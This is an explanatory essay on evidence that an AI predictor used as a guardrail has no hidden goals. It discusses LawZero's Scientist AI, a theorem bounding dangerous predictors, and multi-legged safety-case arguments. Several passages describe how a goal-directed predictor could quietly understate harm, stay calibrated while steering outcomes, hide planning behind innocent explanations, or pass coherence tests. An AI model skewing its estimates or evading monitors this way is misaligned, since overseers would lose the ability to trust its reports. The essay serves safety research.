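# Combining partial evidence that an AI predictor has no goals

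## What is to be shown, and with what evidence

An AI predictor is a trained neural network that takes a question, such as whether a drug will work or whether a program proposed by another AI system would do damage, and returns a probability. Some researchers would like very capable AI to take this form, because a system that only estimates what will happen, without preferring any outcome, seems to avoid much of what makes capable AI dangerous. Most current systems instead learn first by imitating human text and then from rewards for answers that people approve of. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) that both steps can give a network aims that no developer specified.

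Much of this discussion stems from the Scientist AI, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* as an alternative to AI agents, systems that plan and act on their own. They describe an agent as having intelligence, affordances (ways of acting on the world) and goal-directedness. They plan to keep the intelligence, limit the affordances to little more than outputting a probability, and remove the goals. One component generates theories that would explain the data, and another answers questions by averaging over those theories, weighted by how well the evidence supports them. Yoshua Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal to build such a system. LawZero's non-technical overview, *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), still described the work as under way in March 2026.

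### The decision that the evidence has to support

One intended use of such a predictor is as a guardrail. Suppose a company runs an AI agent that writes and executes code. Before each action, the predictor estimates the probability that the action will cause some specified harm, and the company's software blocks the action unless that probability is below a threshold. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) describes a rule of this kind and adds that an action should also be blocked when the predictor is uncertain.

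Someone has to decide whether to rely on this arrangement. If the predictor just makes mistakes, it will let some bad actions through and stop some good ones, and the company can compensate by lowering the threshold. But a predictor that favoured some outcome would make errors that served that outcome, and a low harm estimate for a dangerous action would look like any other low estimate.

Here, a goal is a disposition to choose outputs for their effects in the world, and the no-goal claim is that a given trained predictor has no such disposition. Suppose the evidence stays fixed but people would act differently on the answer. A predictor without a goal would give the same probability, unless the question is itself about the answer's effects. Fornasiere and colleagues use a wider notion, under which a classifier that gives one class double weight already has a preference. A smoke detector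 that goes off too easily is skewed in that way, but it has no goal in the sense used here, because the skew does not depend on what happens after the alarm.

The claim concerns only one network. A predictor with no goal can still be wrong, and people can misuse it or build an agent out of it. For example, a network may only rate chess moves by quality, but adding a few lines of code that play the highest-rated move creates a chess player that tries to win, without changing the network. Bengio and colleagues accept that the software around a goal-free predictor may make the overall system an agent. Goals also come in degrees, so in practice the claim has to mean that the network has no goal strong enough to matter for the use in question.

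### Predicting an agent and being one

A good predictor has to model agents, since much of what people ask about depends on them. To estimate whether a fraudster will try again, a network needs some representation of what he wants and how he might get it, but this representation does not give the network his aims. Bengio compares the ideal predictor to a very good simulator of the laws of physics, which would have no preference among states of the world. Such a simulator would not scheme even when simulating people who do.

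Networks trained on ordinary human text are harder to classify. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that such a network, as a model of text, is not goal-directed. But sampling from it in a context that sets up a goal often produces agent-like behaviour, because the people it imitates are agents.

We can't tell the two apart by their accuracy. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues note that even carefully calibrated predictions, where about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen, do not prevent deception. A network can return falsehoods because it correctly predicts that people would write them.

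A network with a goal could also predict well nearly everywhere. Suppose it gives the correct probability on all but 20 of 10,000 questions, and those 20 are about harm, where it returns 3% when the correct probability is 30%. Its average squared error would rise by only about 0.00015, which would hardly show in an ordinary accuracy score. Yet those 20 answers may be the ones that lead the guardrail to allow actions it should block.

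Predictions can also make themselves true. Bengio and colleagues give a toy case in which a point moves one step left or right at a time, and the chance of a step to the right equals the probability the predictor announces for it, if that probability is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every announcement in that range is correct. A predictor could therefore announce 3/4 whenever the point is left of some target and 1/4 whenever it is to the right. The point would drift to the target and stay near it, and the forecasts would remain perfectly calibrated.

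### Five lines of evidence

A record of good predictions is not enough to show that an AI predictor has no goals. Five kinds of evidence are available, but none establishes this by itself.

Reviewers can first check whether training is consequence-invariant, meaning that it never rewards or selects a predictor for what its answers bring about. They can look for violations in the training objective, the rule for updating the weights and the rule for choosing which saved version to release. The release rule is easy to overlook, but picking the version whose forecasts did best after release would reward a predictor for the effects of its answers. If they find none of these violations, this shows that training gave no direct reward for a goal. A goal could still have arisen by imitation or by accident, which LawZero's formal argument is meant to rule out.

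For small problems, researchers can compute the right answer and compare the network's answer with it. Suppose a bag holds two coins, one fair and one that lands heads three times in four. Someone draws a coin at random, tosses it twice and gets two heads. Bayes' rule, which revises probabilities in light of evidence, gives a probability of 9/13, about 69%, that the coin is the biased one. Probabilities calculated this way from a stated prior and data, without approximation, are called the exact posterior. The prior and the data determine every number in it, so no answer can be chosen for its effects. A network that matches the exact posterior on thousands of such problems approximates the right calculation on those problems. But the calculation is intractable in general, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, and nobody knows the right answers to the questions a guardrail faces. Researchers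 must still show that the network treats those questions in the same way.

Coherence tests can be run without knowing the correct answers. They can check, for example, that the probability that an action deletes the whole database does not exceed the probability that it deletes some data, and that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one. Bengio and colleagues propose tests with paraphrases, translations, contradictions and entailments, mainly to check that a predictor interprets statements as intended. Passing shows that the tested answers are consistent with each other, but the no-goal claim also requires that they match what the evidence supports. A network could pass while understating every harm from one kind of action, if it did so by amounts that kept its answers consistent.

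Researchers can also inspect the weights, the activity inside the network as it computes an answer, and any explanation the system produces along the way. Fornasiere and colleagues expect that forcing the system to give explicit causal reasoning will make goals harder to hide. The favourable outcome is that a search for a hidden goal finds none. To conclude from this that there is no hidden goal, researchers must also show that their methods would have found one if it existed. Bengio and colleagues concede that a network could hold beliefs that never appear in its verbal explanations. A good predictor also represents many other agents' goals, so the search has to distinguish a goal that the network models from one that drives its outputs.

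Finally, designers can restrict the architecture. The Scientist AI predictor keeps no memory between questions, so an earlier answer cannot affect a later one unless someone includes it in the question. Reviewers can verify this from the code, and it rules out plans that rely on the network's own record of earlier answers. Concluding that the predictor has no goals also requires the premise that a goal needs such memory. Bengio and colleagues argued for this premise in 2025, on the ground that a goal requires a persistent state to keep track of it. The conclusion does not seem to follow, because the weights persist from one question to the next and could hold a fixed goal. The question may also supply the missing history, since in the 2026 design the context of a guardrail question can include a record of past queries.

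### Safety cases, doubt and the Bayes factor

Engineers who have to justify a nuclear plant or a railway signalling system write a safety case, which consists of a claim that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use, the evidence, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. For the guardrail, the top claim would be that this predictor is acceptable for screening this agent's actions in this setting. That claim would depend on smaller claims that the harm estimates are accurate enough, that many individually tolerable actions do not add up to a serious risk, and that the predictor has no goal. The five missing steps belong in the argument, where a reader can see them and object. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents its argument as a formal safety case, and adds that the argument rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee.

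A leg is one line of argument for a claim, with its own evidence and assumptions. One leg consists of the coherence tests and the reasons for thinking that a goal would disturb coherence. A case can have several legs, and how strongly they support the claim together depends partly on whether the claim needs all of them or only one.

Doubt is one minus the probability that a claim is true. Someone who is 90% confident that a predictor has no goal has a doubt of 10%, which is the same as odds of 9 to 1 in favor of the claim. The odds before a new result are called the prior odds. To update them, we multiply by the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. For example, suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or biased, and the biased coin lands heads three quarters of the time. Two heads in a row have a probability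 of 9/16 with the biased coin and 1/4 with the fair one, so the Bayes factor is 9/4, and even odds become 9 to 4 in favor of the biased coin.

The same arithmetic works for a test of a predictor. These numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that 95 in 100 networks without a goal would pass some test, and that 40 in 100 networks with a goal would pass it too. The predictor passes. The Bayes factor is 0.95 divided by 0.40, or about 2.4, and prior odds of 9 to 1 become about 21 to 1:

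| | Odds of no goal | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 9 to 1 | 10% |
| After a pass | about 21 to 1 | about 4.5% |

The same result would take someone who started at even odds to about 2.4 to 1, leaving a doubt of nearly 30%. The prior odds therefore matter a great deal, and facts about training and architecture are mostly useful for choosing them. Coherence tests, inspections and comparisons with exact posteriors can then move the odds. A second test should count for its full Bayes factor only if, among networks with a goal, those that passed the first test are no more likely than the rest to pass the second.

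There are four main views on whether this evidence can be combined into a sound case. One is that the training process provides most of the support, because a goal that nothing in training rewards would arise only by a very unlikely accident. Another is that several partial arguments together give stronger support than one alone, since a flaw in one need not be a flaw in the others. A third view bases confidence on listing the specific reasons why each step might fail, known as defeaters, and answering them one by one. The fourth, sceptical view is that no combination available today justifies relying on the no-goal claim where the stakes are high.

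## The view that the training process makes a goal unlikely

LawZero's case rests mainly on how the predictor is trained. Bengio and colleagues state it as a theorem that bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous network, given random starting weights and other randomness in training. If the theorem's assumptions hold, nobody has to look inside the network and show that it has no goal. But the bound is a product of two numbers, and nobody can compute either in practice.

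Fornasiere and colleagues describe training as starting from a network with random weights, which has no coherent goals because pursuing a goal in a complicated world takes many choices that fit together. Training then moves the network towards an idealized, disinterested scientist, which has no goals either. The difficulty is that real training stops short of this target, and the network might pick up a goal on the way.

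### Human text and a Bayesian target

Bengio and colleagues propose changing the form of the training data to keep a network from acquiring human aims by imitation. An automatic process would label each record either as a factual observation, such as a measurement, a proof or the output of a program, or as a communication act, meaning that someone made a particular claim. For example, the Flat Earth Society claims that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 metres per second squared. The training data would record that the society's FAQ stated this in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false.

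The network then has to explain the record. A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes possible causes, and the predictor gives each one a probability. One candidate must always be that the claim is true, since people often say things because they are true. This matters most in subjects such as history and psychology. The only data there is usually what people said, Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit that runs a podcast. Even in those subjects, the network has to give a probability to the claim, so users can later ask whether it is true rather than what a person would say about it.

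Text that expresses ambition or a wish to survive is then evidence about its author, and training does not push the network to continue in the same voice. This only works if factual questions keep their intended meaning in subjects where the network has seen few verified facts. Bengio and colleagues treat this as an assumption that developers should test. Asked after his 2025 talk which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio named the risk that these meanings drift, which he said he could not completely rule out.

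Training lowers a loss, a number that here measures how far the network's answers are from the exact posterior. The loss reaches zero only when every answer matches the posterior, so a network with zero loss cannot skew its answers to favour an outcome.

### What consequence-invariant training excludes

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes training a model to please people as training it to "care" about the consequences of its outputs. Consequence-invariant training removes those consequences from the training signal. In his talk, Bengio added that the signal must also exclude effects that the predictor only anticipates. Otherwise, a network might learn that biased answers would persuade engineers to give it more computing power, which would reduce its future errors. The method still allows the network to learn to predict the effects of its answers. Developers can also add effects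 they observe later to the data for a new training run, as ordinary records.

Bengio and colleagues also give a formal version based on symmetry. Suppose someone will toss a fair coin next year. We can swap heads and tails in every possible future without changing the past, and the prior assigns the swapped futures the same probabilities as the originals. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats any network and its swapped counterpart alike, for every swap of this kind. A training rule is not consequence-invariant if it favors whichever of two equally accurate networks gives answers that make heads more likely, because the swap would reverse which network it favors.

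In the toy case of the moving point, the announced probability becomes the true one. A predictor could therefore steer the point towards position 5 by announcing a 3/4 chance of a step to the right at both −3 and 3, since both lie to the left of 5. Mirror symmetry prevents this, because a predictor that announces 3/4 at −3 must announce 1/4 at 3. The symmetry still allows a predictor to steer towards 0, since that involves announcing exactly those values. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and say that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the predictor's question language can express, which they have not analysed.

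Fornasiere and colleagues require the symmetry only of the training process, because any real network will make lopsided errors that break it. Even in training, the symmetry is hard to certify from the outside. They also leave to future work exactly how the formal condition relates to the plain rule against rewarding consequences. Predictions that affect what they predict are another unsolved problem. Fornasiere and colleagues would handle these by asking only conditional questions during training, such as how likely an event would be if the predictor answered 40%, but they concede that getting accurate answers to such questions "remains an open problem".

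### The theorem and its proof

Designers choose a harmful event, H, such as an AI system copying itself to an outside server. For each answer, the guardrail software gets two estimates from the predictor: the probability of H if the system releases the answer and the probability of H if the system withholds it. The software converts both to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the estimated log-odds of H by at least a set threshold.

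Many small increases can add up, so Bengio and colleagues define danger over the whole deployment. They call a predictor dangerous if its answers, even with the guardrail in place, raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit compared with releasing no answers. If the guarded answers raised the probability of H from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, the log-odds would increase by about 0.69.

This definition does not mention goals, so a network that understates harm in the right pattern by accident counts as dangerous, and one with a goal that never leads to H does not. The theorem therefore does not show that a predictor has no goals. It concerns goals strong enough to cause the chosen harm, which is close to what a guardrail's users need to know, but only for one harm at a time.

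Three more definitions are needed:

- A **loss band** is the set of all predictors whose loss falls within a narrow interval.
- **R_shell** is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss band at initialization, when the weights are still random.
- **C_bad** is the largest factor by which training raises the dangerous share within a band.

Theorem 5.26 states that at every step of training

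probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Every trained network falls into some loss band, so the overall probability of danger is the average of each band's dangerous share, weighted by how often training lands in that band. By the definition of C_bad, a band's dangerous share after training is at most C_bad times its share at initialization. By the definition of R_shell, the share at initialization is at most R_shell. Each band's dangerous share after training is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell, and so is the average. This proof also assumes that training never reaches a kind of network that had zero probability at initialization.

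Here is an illustration with two bands and a C_bad of 50:

| Band | Trained networks in it | Dangerous share at initialization | Largest share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower loss | 70% | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 200,000 |
| Higher loss | 30% | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 20,000 |

R_shell is 1 in a million, so the theorem gives a bound of 1 in 20,000. The weighted average of the last column is lower, about 1 in 54,000, because most networks end up in the safer band.

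The inequality holds even when training is terrible. If every run ended in a dangerous network, C_bad would be at least 1 million in this example and the bound would be 100% or more. Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem is just algebra once one grants the condition on C_bad. How useful the bound is depends on how small the two numbers are.

### Why dangerous predictors might be rare

The argument for a small R_shell starts from the claim that a serious harm would take many errors. Bengio gave the example of Go in his talk. If only about 1 move in 100 is good enough and a player needs about 100 good moves to win, random play wins with probability 0.01^100, or 10^−200. He concluded that predictors biased towards a difficult goal fill an exponentially small part of the space of predictors.

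Bengio and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to many initially healthy users, the chatbot would have to wear them down over long conversations while the guardrail kept judging its replies safe. With 100 critical turns for each of 100 users, the guardrail would have to make 10,000 wrong judgments. If 1% of predictors in a loss band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They warn that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. R_shell is the actual share of predictors that make the whole pattern of errors.

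The warning matters a lot because a network's errors usually have common causes. One internal feature might make the network underrate the danger of any reply that sounds warm and supportive, and could produce most of the 10,000 errors. If 1 network in 1,000 had such a feature, the share of dangerous networks could be around 1 in 1,000 no matter how many conversations there were.

The paper's appendix has a geometric version that does not multiply separate errors. Subtracting the posterior's answers to 10,000 questions from a network's answers gives 10,000 errors, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with 10,000 dimensions. In the simplest case, networks with the same loss have arrows of the same length, and the arrows point in all directions equally often. Suppose H depends on 100 of these dimensions, and a network is dangerous only if at least 10% of its total squared error lies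 in them. On average, these 100 dimensions contain 1% of the total squared error.

In high dimensions, such shares rarely stray far from their average. Lemma B.5 bounds the fraction of networks that reach the threshold by

exp(−(d/2) × D), where D = v ln(v/p) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − p)).

Here d is the band dimension, v is the threshold and p is the average share. With d = 10,000, v = 0.1 and p = 0.01, D is about 0.1445 and the bound is about exp(−722), or 10^−314.

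The bound depends heavily on the threshold. At 2% instead of 10%, it is about 3 in a billion, and at 1% it disappears. The right threshold depends on how accurate the network is elsewhere, because a harmful pattern fits more easily among the ordinary mistakes of a less accurate network. In the earlier example, the network returns 3% instead of 30% on 20 harm questions out of 10,000. If it is off by 5 percentage points on every other question, those 20 errors make up about 5.5% of its total squared error. If it is off by 10 points, they make up only about 1.4%.

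The calculation also assumes that the loss penalizes errors equally in every direction. In practice, some directions are flat, meaning that the answers can change a lot while the loss barely changes, and networks with a given loss are spread widely along them. Suppose each of the 100 harm dimensions is one question, and the loss gives these questions one eleventh of the weight of the others. For the same loss, a network can then make errors on them about 3.3 times as large. The average share of squared error in those dimensions rises from 1% to 10%, so about half of the networks in the band reach the threshold, compared with a fraction of 10^−314 under equal weighting.

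Bengio and colleagues state that the bound can collapse in this way. As a safeguard, they require safety questions to have a non-negligible weight in the loss. A large enough weight prevents the case just described, but it doesn't rule out every flat direction. Answers to different questions depend on the same network parameters, so a small change to those parameters may shift thousands of harm estimates at once, and nobody has shown how much such a change would typically increase the loss.

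### Why training might not favour them

The argument for a small C_bad is that no training signal favors dangerous networks. The loss rewards accuracy and coherence, and a dangerous predictor has to keep its loss low while making a particular set of errors. Training could favor such predictors only if being dangerous happened to correlate with something that training does select for.

Such a coincidence is possible. A network that predicts people has to work out what a person with a given aim would do. Training may favour networks with good internal machinery for planning just because they predict better. If those networks are also dangerous more often than others with the same loss, training will raise the share of dangerous networks without rewarding danger. Bengio and colleagues recognize that concentration could arise indirectly, through capability, coherence or fit to the data, and C_bad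 is meant to measure it.

In the appendix they write the bound for a single band as the sparsity exponent, which is 722 in the example above, minus three corrections. The first is for how far random initialization departs from an even spread over the band, and the second is for the number of different error patterns that would cause the harm. The third is for how strongly the quantities that training responds to, such as gradients and the curvature of the loss, can pick out dangerous networks. They think initialization could help here, since a network that begins with every answer near 50% starts far from the confident, low estimates of harm that a dangerous one needs.

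They expect the third correction to grow with the harm dimension, here 100, rather than with the much larger band dimension. A correction of 100 or 200 would hardly matter against 722, but one of 800 would remove the bound, and growth in proportion to the harm dimension allows either. So even if they are right about how the correction grows, its size still has to be measured. They suggest starting with networks that have the same loss and checking whether gradients, curvature or the optimizer's state predict which ones belong to a stand-in for the dangerous set.

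### Competent networks are rare too

Researchers call this a counting argument, meaning that it infers what training will produce from how common it is among possible networks. Such an argument has to account for the fact that training routinely finds networks that are extremely rare. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guarantee covers anything a randomly initialized network could not do except by incredible luck. But a random network can't forecast the weather either, and training finds networks that can. His argument relies on the fact that training rewards good forecasts but penalizes the departures from the posterior that serious harm would require.

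The theorem compares networks within a loss band because the risk depends on how many of the competent networks are dangerous, rather than on how rare dangerous networks are among all networks. Suppose that 1 random network in 10 to the power of 1,000 is as accurate as a trained one, and 1 in 10 to the power of 1,002 is both that accurate and dangerous. Accurate, dangerous networks are then extremely rare at initialization, but they make up 1% of the band where training ends. Nobody could measure that 1% by drawing random networks, because none of the networks drawn would be accurate.

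Counting can also support the opposite conclusion. A network with almost any goal would have a low loss if it understood that accurate answers during training would help it achieve that goal, and there are a great many possible goals. Their number doesn't determine how much of a loss band such networks fill, but it does show that a low loss alone is weak evidence against them. Bengio and colleagues answer that a network must eventually return wrong harm estimates to do any damage, and that the loss penalizes these. But their loss is an average over a whole family of questions, and an actual training run samples only some of them. Errors confined to unsampled questions would not affect the loss the developers observe.

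The theorem also assumes a particular starting point for training, and Bengio and colleagues specify that their predictor does not begin as an existing language model. Yet Bengio mentioned fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) as one way to demonstrate the approach on a small scale. He also thinks the mathematics probably won't apply to the first rough systems, because they won't meet all its conditions. A fine-tuned language model starts out imitating people, and the share of dangerous networks around that starting point could be very different from the share among random networks. Good results from such a prototype would be useful evidence about honesty, but the theorem's bound would not apply to it.

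### Harms that the argument does not cover

The definition of a dangerous predictor relies on the posterior's probabilities, so whether a predictor counts as safe depends on the prior and the data. Suppose every record in the data suggests that a new coating is harmless, although it gives off a toxic gas after a year. The posterior would give that harm a low probability, and a predictor that approved the coating would count as safe. Bengio and colleagues accept that the posterior can be mistaken, but reply that when the data leave a hazard uncertain, the posterior reflects the uncertainty and the guardrail should withhold the answer. This helps when the evidence is thin, but not when it is misleading. They also assume that nobody has engineered the prior or the data to steer the result, and they leave aside most of the worry that a correct posterior might contain malign hypotheses.

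A network might also encode information that it can't or doesn't put into words. Researchers call the problem of getting a model to report this information truthfully "eliciting latent knowledge", and Bengio says he has not solved it. He makes the weaker claim that, with enough data and computing power, the predictor may leave out something it has learned but will not be confidently wrong. He argues that this is enough for safety if the guardrail treats "unknown" as a reason to block.

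Bengio and colleagues also consider a hidden planner in the weights that gives innocent explanations while it skews the harm estimates. They reply that either the planning shows up in the explanations, where people can find it, or the network has to keep up a coordinated pattern of errors, which the theorem covers. The reply is reasonable, but its second half depends on R_shell and C_bad, so it offers no separate protection against a hidden planner if those numbers turn out to be large.

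The argument is weakest for harms that need only one or two wrong answers. Bengio and colleagues restrict it to harms that would take many errors or very large ones, and LawZero lists one-off honest mistakes among the things it does not cover. This is a serious restriction for a guardrail on an AI agent that runs code, because an agent with a harmful goal can try thousands of actions and needs the guardrail to approve only one bad one. The network's errors don't have to be coordinated, because the agent can search for one. Bengio made much the same point to 80,000 Hours, calling the completely adversarial case hopeless because no guardrail is perfect. He hopes to avoid it by training the agent and the guardrail together.

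The theorem also concerns a single predictor. It is an open question whether the guarantee still holds when several predictors interact or when an agent is built on top of one.

### Testing the claim, and the fallback

Bengio and colleagues say that neither R_shell nor C_bad can be computed directly in practice, but they propose a way to test their claim that R_shell is small. Researchers would train many networks from independent random starts and record which loss band each falls into. They would then search those bands for dangerous predictors, either by red-teaming (deliberately trying to provoke harmful behaviour) or by automated search. Finding many in a narrow band would refute the claim. Bengio and colleagues do not report having run this test.

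A search for dangerous predictors can find them even if they are very rare, so a few finds would show that they exist in the band but not how common they are. To estimate how common they are, researchers need samples drawn in known proportions. The authors suggest using methods from statistical physics or Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics, a form of training with added noise that can sample networks instead of only seeking the best one.

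Bengio and colleagues write that empirical probes can refute a small R_shell but cannot certify it. If researchers drew 3,000 networks at random from a band and found no dangerous ones, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 networks in the band are dangerous, provided they could recognize a dangerous network. No feasible number of samples could support a figure like 10 to the power of −314. That would take an argument about the structure of networks, and so far Bengio and colleagues have a plausible sketch of one.

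Appendix A of the paper offers a simpler result for readers who don't accept the condition on C_bad. As training continues with more and more computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, so its guarded behaviour approaches that of the posterior. If a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the risk of H below the limit, the trained system will eventually do so too. This result needs no assumption about how common dangerous networks are, but it does need the predictor to converge, which the authors assume. It also needs the posterior's own guardrail to be good enough over a whole deployment, which someone would have to check for each use. The result gives no rate of convergence, so developers can't use it to work out how far a finished network still is from the posterior.

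## The view that several partial arguments add up

Nobody has measured the two numbers in LawZero's theorem, so the training argument may leave a careful reader only moderately confident that a predictor has no goal. People who favour combining arguments think other evidence can raise that confidence, even if each piece is weak, as long as the pieces would fail for different reasons.

Suppose each of five tests would pass 90% of predictors without a goal and 30% of predictors with one. A single pass has a Bayes factor of 3, so it moves even odds to 3 to 1, or 75% confidence that the predictor has no goal. Few people would rely on a guardrail at that level of confidence.

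Bayes factors multiply when the results are independent given the truth, which means that among predictors without a goal, passing some of the tests does not change the chance of passing the others, and the same holds among predictors with a goal. About 59% of predictors without a goal would then pass all five tests (0.9^5), compared with about 0.24% of predictors with one (0.3^5). The ratio is 3^5, or 243, which moves even odds to 243 to 1, a probability of 99.6%. Someone who started at 9 to 1 against the no-goal claim would end at 27 to 1 in favour of it.

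### Proof and testing in safety engineering

Engineers often build a safety system with two channels of different design, so that a single fault is unlikely to disable both. A safety case can likewise support one claim with several different arguments. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) call this a multi-legged argument in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*. The safety case for Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station used one for the software in its main protection system. A British defence standard for safety-critical software also recommended two legs, one using logical proof and the other statistical testing.

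Proof and testing have different weaknesses. A proof can show that a program does exactly what its specification says, but the specification may not describe what the plant needs. Testing doesn't rely on the formal specification, but no feasible number of tests covers everything, and the test conditions may not match real use. Bloomfield and Littlewood work through an example in which the claim is that the software fails less than once in 1,000 demands. The proof rests on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and so does the testing. Even if the testing assumption holds, a 10% doubt remains because the tests are limited.

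The proof leg alone then leaves a 10% doubt. The testing leg leaves 19%, because its assumption may be false (10%) or the tests may mislead even if it is true (10% of the remaining 90%). If the two assumptions are independent, multiplying the doubts gives 1.9%, so confidence rises to 98.1%.

The assumptions are probably not independent. Bloomfield and Littlewood point out that if engineers misjudged how people would use the system, they may also have misunderstood its requirements. If the assumptions were independent, the chance that both are false would be 1%. If that chance were 5% instead, the same formula would give a combined doubt of 5.5%, nearly three times as high as under independence. If it were 10%, the combined doubt would be 10%, no better than with the proof alone.

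Designers can try to choose legs whose assumptions are unlikely to fail together, but Bloomfield and Littlewood expect that each leg will then need more evidence. They also cite research showing that physicists around the world overstated the accuracy of their measurements of constants such as the speed of light, despite checking one another's work for more than a century.

The record of similar systems could provide another partial argument. Fenton, Littlewood and colleagues (1998), in *Assessing Dependability of Safety Critical Systems using Diverse Evidence*, report that good experience with earlier products raises confidence in a new one only modestly. For it to raise confidence further, an assessor must already hold something close to the belief that the record was supposed to justify. This would limit how much evidence earlier predictors trained by the same method could provide that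 a new one has no goals.

### Littlewood and Wright's model

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, wanted to know how much a second leg adds when the assumptions are related. They built a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of uncertain facts with a table of probabilities for each one, given the facts that directly influence it. Theirs has five main parts:

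- The system's true probability of failure on each demand, which nobody knows. The claim is that it is no more than 1 in 1,000.
- Whether the specification is correct. If it is wrong, the system is likely to be worse.
- Whether the test oracle is correct. The oracle is whatever decides if the output of each test is right.
- The verification result. With a correct specification, flawless systems usually pass and flawed ones rarely do. With a wrong specification, every system passes.
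- The test result. With a correct oracle, a system that fails with probability s gets through n tests without a failure with probability (1 − s)^n. With a wrong oracle, no failure ever shows up.

The assumptions about what happens when the specification or oracle is wrong are deliberately pessimistic. Doubt about the specification also passes into doubt about the oracle, since engineers who misunderstand what a system should do will probably misjudge its test outputs too. The assessor has to state a probability for each of the four combinations of right and wrong. After both legs succeed, the remaining doubt is

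P(failure probability above 1 in 1,000, and both legs succeed) ÷ P(both legs succeed).

In one example, the assessor is 65% confident in the specification and 50% confident in the oracle, and the system passes 4,602 tests. Verification alone leaves 12% doubt, as does testing alone, but together they leave 4.5%. About 88% of this remaining doubt comes from the case where both the specification and the oracle are wrong, which the assessor initially gave a 10% chance.

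This is the paper's main positive result, but it depends on an odd feature of the example. The oracle has a 71% chance of being right if the specification is wrong, and only a 38% chance if the specification is right. The legs therefore tend to compensate for each other, which is the opposite of what Littlewood and Wright expect in practice. They give the covariance, a measure of how far the two tend to be right together, as 0.075, but the probabilities they list make it −0.075. Changing only this association in their formula gives the following doubts:

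| Specification and oracle | Verification alone | Testing alone | Both legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tend not to fail together (−0.075) | 12.0% | 12.4% | 4.5% |
| Fail independently | 12.0% | 12.6% | 6.9% |
| Tend to fail together (+0.075) | 12.0% | 12.9% | 9.1% |

With the more realistic positive association, the second leg removes about a quarter of the doubt instead of nearly two thirds. In another of their examples, which does have a positive association, the gain is similarly modest, as verification alone leaves a doubt of 12%, testing alone leaves 7.4%, and the two together leave 6.2%.

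### How good news can lower confidence

Littlewood and Wright also found that adding a favourable second leg can weaken the overall case. In their most striking example, the assessor starts out 80% confident in the claim. Successful verification on its own raises this to 96.6%, and 10,006 tests without a failure on their own raise it to 99.96%. With both, confidence is only 96.7%, so adding the verification to the tests makes the doubt nearly 90 times as large.

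The reason is that the verification result is also evidence about the specification. The assessor in this example thinks that about 80% of systems built to a correct specification meet the target, but only about 1% are flawless. Verification against a correct specification almost never passes a flawed system, so the probability of a pass is only about 1%. A pass is certain if the specification is wrong, which makes it roughly 100 times as probable as under a correct specification. A pass therefore raises the assessor's probability that the specification is wrong from 0.04% to 3.7%.

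If the specification is wrong, the system is probably bad, and the oracle is probably wrong too. The 10,006 clean tests then provide no reassurance, because a wrong oracle would have missed the failures. Verification is still useful without any testing, since it rules out nearly all flawed systems if the specification is right. But once the tests have ruled out most of the bad systems, verification mainly casts doubt on the specification.

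Littlewood and Wright concede that some of the beliefs in this example look unrealistic, and they take no position on whether real assessors would hold beliefs that produce the effect. But the effect doesn't require such extreme numbers. An assessor might be 80% confident in the specification and 80% confident in the oracle, and think the two are either both right or both wrong. With otherwise ordinary values from the paper, its formula gives a doubt of 8.8% after testing alone and 10.4% after adding a successful verification.

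They found no case in which successful testing lowered confidence after a successful verification, and they conjecture that none is possible in their model. They prove this for the stricter claim that the system never fails. A flawless system is certain to pass every test, so a pass can't be more probable for a flawed system than for a flawless one. More generally, a favourable result lowers confidence only if, given everything already known, it is more probable when the claim is false than when it is true.

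### Varied evidence and unreliable instruments

Philosophers of science have a similar principle, the variety-of-evidence thesis, according to which more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. For example, high readings from two different thermometers seem to be better evidence of a fever than two high readings from the same one.

Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, showed that this can fail when the instruments may be unreliable. In their model, a hypothesis makes some testable consequence more likely, and an instrument reports whether the consequence holds. The instrument is reliable with probability r, in which case it is always right. Otherwise it ignores the facts and gives a positive report with probability a. For two positive reports about the same consequence, using two instruments is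 better than using one twice only if

2(1 − a)(1 − r) < 1.

Suppose that each instrument has a 30% chance of being reliable (r) and that an unreliable one has a 20% chance of giving a positive report (a). Suppose also that the hypothesis starts at 50% and that the consequence holds exactly when the hypothesis is true. Two positive reports then raise the probability of the hypothesis to 90.8% if they come from different instruments, but to 92.1% if they come from the same one. An unreliable instrument would rarely give two positive reports in a row, so the second report is good evidence that the instrument works.

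Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, questioned this picture of unreliability. Bovens and Hartmann's unreliable instrument in effect produces each report independently at random, but many real faults persist. A scale that reads too heavy will do so every time. When Claveau modelled unreliable sources as having a fixed bias, independent sources again provided stronger support than a shared one. The thesis could still fail when he allowed for partial independence, but only if the sources were at least 82% likely to be unreliable.

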